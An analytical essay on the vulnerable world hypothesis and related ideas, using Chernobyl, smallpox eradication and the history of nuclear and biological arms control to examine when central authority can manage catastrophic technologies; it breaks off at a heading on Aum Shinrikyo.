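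Changing motives would do little against Type-1 dangers. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilisation, the apocalyptic residual must shrink to zero. Bostrom suggests that halving it might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because we do not know whether an easy new weapon would let an ordinary person kill a million people, everyone alive, or some number in between. Half as many attackers would probably still be too many if each could kill everyone, and if each could kill only a million, there might never have been enough of them to devastate civilisation. Halving their number makes a difference only in a narrow range between these cases.

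According to the formula, halving f halves the risk when there are 10,000 capable people. With a million, it reduces the risk from 63% to 39%, and with ten million it makes almost no difference. Efforts to change motives are therefore most useful while few people have the dangerous skill. Bostrom makes a similar point about screening laboratory staff in the first years after a discovery, when using the discovery still takes expertise and special equipment.

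Bostrom is more hopeful that motives could change in Type-2a cases, because only a few governments would have to change theirs. If the nuclear powers trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less worrying. In Type-2b cases, greater altruism would help only where the temptation was small. If people became willing to give up 2% of their income instead of 1% to avoid doing harm, they would still do harm for a gain of 3%.

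The remaining options are preventive policing, which could stop individuals, and global governance, which could restrain states. An easily made pathogen would require both, since a government might refuse to monitor its own citizens. Bostrom concludes that only the two together could protect civilisation against most vulnerabilities. He recognises that universal surveillance and a powerful global authority would also create dangers, but he does not weigh those dangers.

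### Objections to the hypothesis

Very few people want to kill on a massive scale, and fewer still have the skill, so one in a million may be much too high. As the last column of the table shows, if only one attempt in 100 succeeds, it takes 100 times as many capable people to produce the same risk. Scientists who could make a dangerous pathogen have also spent years in training and usually work alongside others, so they may be less likely to act than a random member of the public. On the other hand, Sotos points out that someone might acquire the skill in order to end civilisation. Bostrom does not measure the residual. If the objection is right, the risk is lower at any given level of technology, but a world in which almost anyone could kill billions would still be in danger.

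Membership of the residual can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of it, so governments could reduce the risk by opposing totalitarianism. If he is right, oppressive surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. But his main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. The story makes the idea plausible but does not show how common such cases are.

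Other objections concern the urn. Inventions build on one another, so each draw gives clues about the next. Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom accepts that the simple urn is unrealistic and suggests imagining balls whose texture hints at their colour, elastic bands joining some of them, and a crowd of people all grabbing at once. These changes make foresight possible, but the crowd makes restraint harder, and a map of possible technologies might also help people find the black balls.

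New inventions can also protect people, and a good enough defence would reduce the number of people able to devastate civilisation. Sotos replies that each new attack may need its own defence, and that inventing one is only the first step. Health authorities must detect and identify a pathogen, test a remedy, and perhaps make and distribute billions of doses before the disease takes hold. This is a strong objection to relying on vaccines or drugs for a particular pathogen, but it applies less to better air filtration, which can work before anyone has identified the pathogen.

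The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2018 that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked at the theoretical lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

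This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weak evidence against a sudden one. In the easy nukes story, the figures would have looked normal until someone made the discovery. But this reply makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Long survival cannot refute it, because a black ball might still lie deeper in the urn. If a dangerous technology appeared and civilisation survived, a defender could say that the world had already moved far enough from the default condition. Bostrom offers the hypothesis mainly as a way of thinking about possible dangers, and it is more useful for asking how a particular technology might escape control than for predicting that one will.

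Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. Some extreme scenarios call for more government and others for less, and they are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Since he does not estimate that probability, we cannot work out from his paper how much freedom or national independence would be worth giving up.

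### Fragility without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilisation would not be safe even if no single technology could destroy it. Individually harmless inventions might together make society so fragile that one large shock could bring it down. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock sufficient for complete collapse becomes almost certain.

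The arithmetic is the same as for the apocalyptic residual, with parts of a system in place of people. If a system needs all N of its parts, and each fails independently with probability F, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. When each part has a 1% chance of failing, a system of ten parts has a 9.6% chance of failing and a system of 100 parts has a 63% chance.

Manheim uses farming as an example. A traditional family farm needed people to run it, a blacksmith and draught animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may rely on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and the same fault can affect thousands of farms at once. Firms often don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

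Spare parts can make a system much more reliable. If either of two independent parts can do the job and each has a 1% chance of failing, both fail only once in 10,000 times. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks reliable in this way, but he argues that they prepare for the failures they expect. Firms also spend less on safety than would be best for society, because a company can lose no more than its own business, however much its failure harms others. Moderate spending on safety may even make things worse, because if failures become rare but remain possible, society has time to build something far more complex before the next one.

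Complete collapse also requires that society be unable to return to simpler technology, and that failures spread from one system to another or share a common cause. Manheim finds some evidence for each condition. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* connects his idea with the "global polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled and make one another worse.

Preventive policing would not remove this danger, because nobody has to intend harm. Manheim recommends looking for hidden dependencies and investing in technologies that make society more resilient. He says the hypothesis would be false if new technology began to favour resilience over efficiency in every critical system. The actual failures he cites, such as the pigment shortage and an outage at the software company Salesforce, fell far short of a global catastrophe.

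## Why might central management fail even where authority is strong?

Bostrom's two remedies for a vulnerable world, preventive policing and global governance, give authorities more power. But an authority can have all the power it needs and still manage a technology badly. It may discover the danger too late, lack facts that only local people know, fail to foresee how a complicated system will break down, or hear only good news from its own staff.

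Few governments have had more control over a technology than the Soviet government had over nuclear power. Its ministries and their institutes designed, built and ran the reactors, and until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to one of those ministries. Even so, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986.

### What happened at Chernobyl

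The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes its flaws. Water flowed past the fuel to cool it and also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in some conditions a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further.

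Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Most rods had graphite hanging beneath them, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, so the reaction in the lower part of the reactor could speed up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

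On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power cut. The reactor's power fell much too low, and they could raise it only to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods. During the test the pumps slowed and more water turned to steam. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to descend, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

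The IAEA advisers were not certain what started the surge, but they thought the descending rods were probably decisive. In 1986 Soviet officials had blamed the operators almost entirely. The advisers put more of the blame on the design, though they still considered some of the operators' decisions very poor. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, rejected even that criticism of the operators. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to ban its operation.

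### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. The harm becomes clear only after the technology is widely used. By then other industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Greater authority solves only part of this problem. A government can order every power station of one type to close, but its cities would still need electricity, and no order can make its scientists foresee a harm that nobody has thought of.

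In 1968 two Soviet ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor for Chernobyl. The next year they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to obtain, although it ranked worst of three options in the planning documents on engineering and economic grounds. The designers had calculated that the reaction would eventually stop if an RBMK lost all its cooling water. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that it would accelerate instead. The Soviet Union had 15 RBMKs by 1986.

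But the dilemma explains only part of the failure. From 1973, measurements at the first RBMK had shown the dangerous effect of steam, and engineers had proposed better rods and a faster shutdown system years before the accident. Within about six weeks of the explosion, the authorities announced their main technical improvements, including extra absorbers and limits on how far operators could raise the rods. They could probably have made the reactors safer much earlier without closing them.

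Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct. An authority can follow this advice before it knows what the harm will be, for example by trying several designs on a small scale. The advice helps less with a black ball, because the first mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

### Facts that the centre does not have

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planning board could run an economy well, because the relevant facts never exist in one place. A manager knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which boats are leaving half empty. Such facts can change before anyone reports them. To compile statistics, officials must also group things that differ in place and quality, and this loses details that a good decision may depend on.

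Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of users economise without knowing why the price rose.

The safety of the Chernobyl reactor depended partly on how many control rods were inside it and how far they were inserted. A computer 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the standard measure of this. At low power, the operators had to rely heavily on experience and might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, which no ministry in Moscow could have done for them.

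The operators in turn had not been told something the designers knew, which was that the emergency shutdown might not work with too few rods in place. They thought the minimum number of rods served to keep the power evenly spread. This was scientific knowledge, and Hayek accepts that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of that kind. The designers could have explained it on a single page. The knowledge problem is a good reason not to run a reactor from the capital, but it does not excuse the failure to warn the staff.

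Replying to Hayek, the economists Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue that computers make central planning more practical than he believed. Better sensors and faster computers would have helped at Chernobyl, but they are less useful when nobody knows what to measure.

Leaving decisions to the market would not solve the problem either. Prices reflect what buyers want and what sellers can supply, but they usually leave out externalities, such as the harm a laboratory leak might do to strangers. Hayek's argument therefore supports giving local people discretion more than it supports leaving dangerous technologies unregulated.

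### Accidents that start with small failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a different argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features. The first is complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to intervene. Several small failures can then combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, however rarely they happen.

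Safeguards can make a system more complex. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other, so 100 parts make 4,950 pairs. Adding ten safeguards increases the parts by 10% but the pairs by 21%, to 5,995. Most pairs will never cause trouble, and a good safeguard may still be worth adding. But engineers cannot test every combination of failures, especially those in which three or four things go wrong together.

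Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, whereas tight coupling requires them to follow a prepared plan at once. A stronger central authority can enforce the plan more strictly, but this does not help if the plan is wrong.

Chernobyl illustrates the danger of safeguards, since the staff were testing one when another probably made the explosion worse. They also improvised, continuing the test at much lower power than planned without understanding the risk. Chernobyl is otherwise a poor example of a normal accident, a term Perrow later reserved for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. Soviet officials had left known faults uncorrected, and the IAEA advisers thought a proper independent review would surely have found the design faults.

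### Why subordinates hide bad news

An authority that can punish people for failure also gives them a reason to conceal it, so a more powerful authority may know less about what is going wrong. Suppose a warning must pass through five officials in turn, each with an 80% chance of passing it on. The warning reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If fear of blame reduces each official's chance to 50%, the probability falls to about 3%.

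Governments often try to solve this problem with a second source of information. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of delivering the warning, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. The KGB, the Soviet security service, provided such a route. In February 1979 its head, Yuri Andropov, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret letter, *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*. He reported that builders of the second unit had put pillars up to 100 millimetres out of place and that a manager had ordered workers to fill in foundations over damaged waterproofing. KGB informants had said that construction managers often tried to hide such faults from the plant's administrators.

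Such warnings sometimes had an effect. According to *Construction Flaws*, a commission visited the first unit two weeks after Andropov's letter, confirmed that builders had broken the rules, and set a timetable for the remaining repairs. At other times officials seem to have done nothing. LB.ua (2026) reports that the KGB told the regional party committee about defective pipes delivered in 1976, but that poor pipes kept arriving.

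Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin knew Chornobyl was an accident waiting to happen* (2021) concludes from released KGB files that the government knew of the danger at least three years in advance. But knowing that a plant is badly built doesn't mean knowing that its shutdown button could help to destroy it, and Andropov's letter mentioned neither the rods nor the effect of steam.

Secrecy also kept information from people who needed it. In 1975 an accident at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, although experts recommended a faster shutdown system the following year. The staff at Chernobyl did not learn the accident's real causes. The authorities also classified an accident at Chernobyl in September 1982, according to a note on a KGB document held by the Wilson Center.

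In late 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl unit that later exploded found that lowering the control rods could increase the reaction. The chief designer's organisation told the other plants that it planned to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. Nobody imposed the limit or explained the danger to the operators, apparently because experts believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Complacency did more harm than concealment in this case, since news of the problem had reached the other plants.

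The Soviet system rewarded managers for producing electricity, even when safety suffered. A central authority with different institutions and incentives might have done better. After Three Mile Island, American companies and regulators made far-reaching changes to prevent another accident, but the Soviet industry did not act on the same lessons.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seem to contradict Perrow, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work every day but rarely suffer disasters. High-reliability theory attributes their success to constant training, spare staff and equipment, leaders who put safety first, and rewards for people who report mistakes. Authority can also move to whoever knows most. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees a problem on the flight deck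 can stop a landing, even though the captain commands the ship.

This is a strong reply to the claim that strict organisations must hide bad news or ignore local knowledge. It is less reassuring about existential risk, because a carrier's crew can learn from thousands of landings, including near-accidents, but people can't learn to prevent extinction by going through it repeatedly.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the command of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the forces had disciplined staff, many backups and strong reasons to avoid accidents, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. But in formerly classified archives Sagan found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of "close calls". He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

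A supporter of high-reliability theory could reply that the backups worked, since none of these incidents led to war. The incidents alone cannot show how close any of them came to causing one. But if an organisation conceals its near misses, its clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and its staff have less to learn from.

### The eradication of smallpox

Central coordination can also succeed on a global scale. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease still infected an estimated ten million or more people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

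Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It caused a visible rash, had no animal host, and seldom spread from people without symptoms. The vaccine gave years of protection, and the virus did not evolve to escape it. Both superpowers also wanted to eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and donated large amounts of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led it from 1966.

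The WHO set the goal of eradicating smallpox but learned from people in the field. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, health workers vaccinated people around each outbreak instead of the whole population. This worked so well that the campaign used it elsewhere. Because some governments concealed outbreaks, health workers searched from house to house, and the campaign eventually offered cash rewards for reporting cases.

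However, the WHO could not force any government to take part, so its success shows the value of coordination more than of strong authority. Its earlier campaign against malaria, which began in 1955, relied heavily on insecticides. Mosquitoes evolved resistance, and in 1969 the WHO dropped worldwide eradication as an immediate goal.

### When central management works

Central management is easiest when there are few sites, the dangerous activity is visible, the technology changes slowly, and the people involved agree on the aim. Smallpox and the Soviet reactors met these conditions to different degrees:

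| Condition | Smallpox campaign | Soviet reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Few sites | No, but workers could contain each outbreak separately | Yes, 15 reactors |
| Visible activity | Yes, the rash was easy to recognise | The reactors were visible, but their design faults were not |
| Slow change | Yes, the same vaccine kept working | The design changed slowly, but conditions inside a reactor could change in seconds |
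| Agreed aims | Largely | No, safety competed with output |

There were fewer reactor sites to manage than smallpox sites, yet the smallpox campaign was the one that succeeded. This suggests a fifth condition for success, which is that people can safely report bad news to someone independent enough to act on it. An authority can create that condition by protecting people who report faults and separating regulators from producers. It can also reduce the number of sites by licensing them.

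Dangerous work can be hard to detect, even for a strong authority. Many small laboratories may use the same equipment for harmless and dangerous research, and a government may hide its own program, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. If techniques also change every few months, inspectors may not know what to look for.

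## How well have states controlled nuclear and biological weapons?

States have controlled the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected, but they have not removed the danger that the owners will use them. Only nine states have them, and two of those, Russia and the United States, could still start a catastrophic war within minutes. A treaty bans biological weapons completely, but nobody inspects laboratories to enforce it, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

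### Why nuclear weapons are comparatively easy to control

Producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes a large industrial plant. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, so a country must greatly increase that share. Plutonium comes from reactors, and extracting it requires a separate plant. These facilities are expensive, employ many people and use specialised equipment that other countries can refuse to sell. A terrorist group could hardly build one, and a government would find it difficult to hide one for long.

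The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) takes advantage of this bottleneck. It is less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

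In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason few states have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret enrichment work before the 1991 Gulf War. But because bomb material is hard to produce, other governments have usually had years to notice a programme and respond.

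### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would cost the attacker more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose that country A is thinking of attacking country B:

1. A knows where B's missile silos are and could destroy most of them.
2. B also has submarines that A cannot find, with enough warheads to destroy A's largest cities.
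3. A's leaders expect B to retaliate, so they do not attack.
4. B's leaders know that their submarines would survive, so they have no need to fire early for fear of losing their weapons.

If A has hidden submarines too, neither country gains by striking first. But this holds only if the submarines stay hidden, their missiles can get past any defences, and someone survives to give the order. A must also believe that B would retaliate, even though doing so would no longer save B.

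A simple calculation shows why vulnerable weapons are dangerous. Imagine a leader who cares only about how many of the country's own people die. If the enemy strikes first, L people die. If the leader strikes first, the enemy's surviving weapons kill K people. When the probability that the enemy is about to attack is p, waiting costs pL deaths on average and striking first costs K. Striking first therefore looks better when

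p > K / L

Suppose L is 100 million. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, K might be 10 million, and any suspicion above 10% would favour attacking. If the enemy had secure submarines, K might be 95 million, and the leader would have to be more than 95% sure.

The enemy's leader can do the same calculation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how each side might attack only because it feared that the other was about to. The thresholds in this example are unrealistic because real leaders have moral and political reasons not to start a nuclear war, but the example shows why a state might want its rival's weapons to be secure as well as its own.

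States often do the reverse because of the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. For example, a country may build a missile shield purely for defense, but a rival may respond by building more missiles because it fears the shield could stop the few that survived a first strike. China's nuclear expansion is a current example. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China may now have up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces. The apparent purpose is to strengthen its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But advocates of a larger American arsenal cite China's new deployments as a reason to deploy more warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its annual survey.

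Keeping missiles in silos also creates a danger that a false alarm could start a war. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take much less. To avoid losing the missiles in its silos, a government can launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, a policy known as launch on warning. This may strengthen deterrence, but it leaves little time to discover that a warning is false. A country with secure submarines could wait, since it could retaliate even if it lost every silo.

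### Two near misses

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Four Soviet submarines nearby each carried a nuclear torpedo, but the American crews hunting them did not know this. On 27 October American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The US government had told the Soviet government what this signal meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew. They had lost contact with Moscow, their batteries were low, and the heat on board was severe.

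Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

There is only weak evidence for the popular claim that Arkhipov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. Orlov told his story decades later, and some other Soviet submarine officers doubted it. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. He thought the captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack. A nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to a general war, but it would have come at a very bad time. A Soviet missile had shot down an American plane over Cuba the same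 day, and some of Kennedy's advisers were urging him to bomb the island.

The second case is a false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellites, and that ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

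The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought this was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disagreed in 2006, saying that no single person could have started or prevented a war because the leadership needed confirmation from several systems. Russia had an obvious interest in saying this, but Petrov's job was indeed to report attacks, and he could not launch anything himself. His superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, but they would have had only minutes, and the Soviet Union was unusually afraid of an American attack in 1983.

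That fear matters because people judge an alarm partly by how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If leaders put the chance of an attack that night at one in 100,000, they should give an alarm about a 1% chance of being genuine. If they are in a crisis and put the chance at one in 100, they should be about 91% sure the alarm is genuine. If they have overestimated the danger, a false alarm could persuade them to fire.

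In both 1962 and 1983, several more things would have had to go wrong before a nuclear war began, so saying that one man's decision saved the world is an exaggeration. But both incidents show that control over nuclear weapons has sometimes depended on how tired or frightened officers interpreted bad information.

### Fewer warheads, but a slowing decline

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen by more than 80%. SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 are:

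| Status | Warheads |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert | 2,100 to 2,200 |

Most of the reduction in nuclear arsenals followed the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow signed treaties and made cuts on their own initiative. Smaller arsenals limit the damage a full-scale war could do, including through nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. But the chance of war has not necessarily fallen by as much. For example, a country with 200 well-hidden warheads may be less tempted to fire early than one with 2,000 that an enemy could destroy.

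The decline in nuclear warheads may also be about to end. Kristensen and Korda point out that the total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Their estimate of the usable stockpile rose by about 130 warheads during 2025, partly because they reassessed Russia's forces. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile, and President Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal.

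### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired as scheduled on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer.

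American officials argued that the treaty was out of date. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno objected that it bound only one nuclear power besides the United States and left out both China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range tactical weapons. This is a good reason to want a broader treaty, but a weaker reason to give up the existing limits before negotiating one, especially as China argues that the two largest powers should reduce their arsenals first. Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

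The public also lost information when the treaty ended. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on data the two countries declared under New START, but must now rely more on their own estimates. If governments face similar uncertainty about their rivals, they may prepare for the worst.

No replacement is close. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that he liked the idea of limiting nuclear weapons but that it was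 hard to ask a country to give up half its arsenal (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

Smaller steps may be more realistic. Russia and the United States still follow risk-reduction measures that they negotiated during the Cold War, such as telling each other before they test certain missiles. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests extending such notifications to include China and setting up a Chinese crisis centre to communicate with those in Washington and Moscow. China has a notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States, although it voluntarily gave Washington notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. These measures address the kind of misunderstanding that made 1962 and 1983 dangerous, but they would not reduce any arsenal.

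### The Non-Proliferation Treaty under strain

The members of the NPT meet every few years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The conference president said an important obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for Russia and the United States to begin talks on a successor to New START, according to a draft described in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

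The NPT remains in force even when a review conference ends without a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that future reviews should not focus on such disputes. These failures are therefore poor evidence that most members want to abandon the treaty.

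Iran is more worrying than the missing document. It has enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade, though it says its programme is civilian. WTOP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported in May that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The scarcity of weapons material makes nuclear weapons governable only if someone can keep track of that material. Other countries may also conclude that a state without nuclear weapons is easier to attack. SIPRI reports that influential figures, including some world leaders, already recommend nuclear weapons as protection against a hostile state.

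### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear powers have begun to use AI in the systems that control their weapons. The details are secret, but Kristensen and Korda report that experts assume it is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, rather than for launch decisions or advising leaders during a crisis.

Governments readily endorse the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi did so in 2024, as did India at the United Nations in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Khaama Press' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts With Putin and Xi* (2026) cites a newspaper report that discussions before the Shenzhen summit explored a possible agreement on the subject.

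But the principle alone might achieve little. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn it into operational safeguards. Petrov could doubt the satellite reports because he knew the satellites' weaknesses and could check the reports against radar. An officer who had five minutes to respond to a single confident assessment from an AI system, with no independent evidence, would still be making the decision, but might have no good reason to doubt the assessment.

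### Why biological weapons are harder to control

A biological weapon uses a living organism, such as a bacterium or virus, or a poison that one produces. Making one requires no material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium, because dangerous microbes exist in nature and in ordinary research collections. A laboratory that works on them may be no larger than a house, and its equipment and knowledge are usually "dual-use", meaning they serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. For example, scientists developing a vaccine need to understand how a disease infects people, and the same understanding could help someone spread it deliberately.

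Some agents can also multiply and spread on their own, so a single release could reach other countries. Most governments find such agents unattractive because the disease might spread back to their own people. That risk would not deter members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who want to destroy civilisation.

### A ban without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and most countries have joined it. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, when President Nixon concluded that they added little to its nuclear deterrent. The convention has helped make biological warfare disreputable, and no government now openly claims the right to these weapons. But it created no body of inspectors. Parties to the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members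 can block an investigation.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the states responsible for administering it, but violated it from the beginning. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did secret weapons research alongside medical work. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax and smallpox, even though the Soviet Union had helped to eradicate smallpox.

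In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it. In 1992 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and found that most victims had been living or working in a narrow zone downwind of the facility on a single day. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had already defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted that year that it had existed.

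The Soviet programme is strong evidence that signing a treaty is not enough to control biological weapons. It also shows that small, hidden laboratories are not the only problem, because the programme was enormous and still escaped detection for years by resembling civilian science.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on biological weapons inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and biodefence secrets. The first objection is reasonable, since a weapons laboratory might remove the evidence before inspectors arrived. But after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. Those inspectors had unusually broad powers over a defeated country, so the case shows that verification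 is possible, but not that most states would accept it.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

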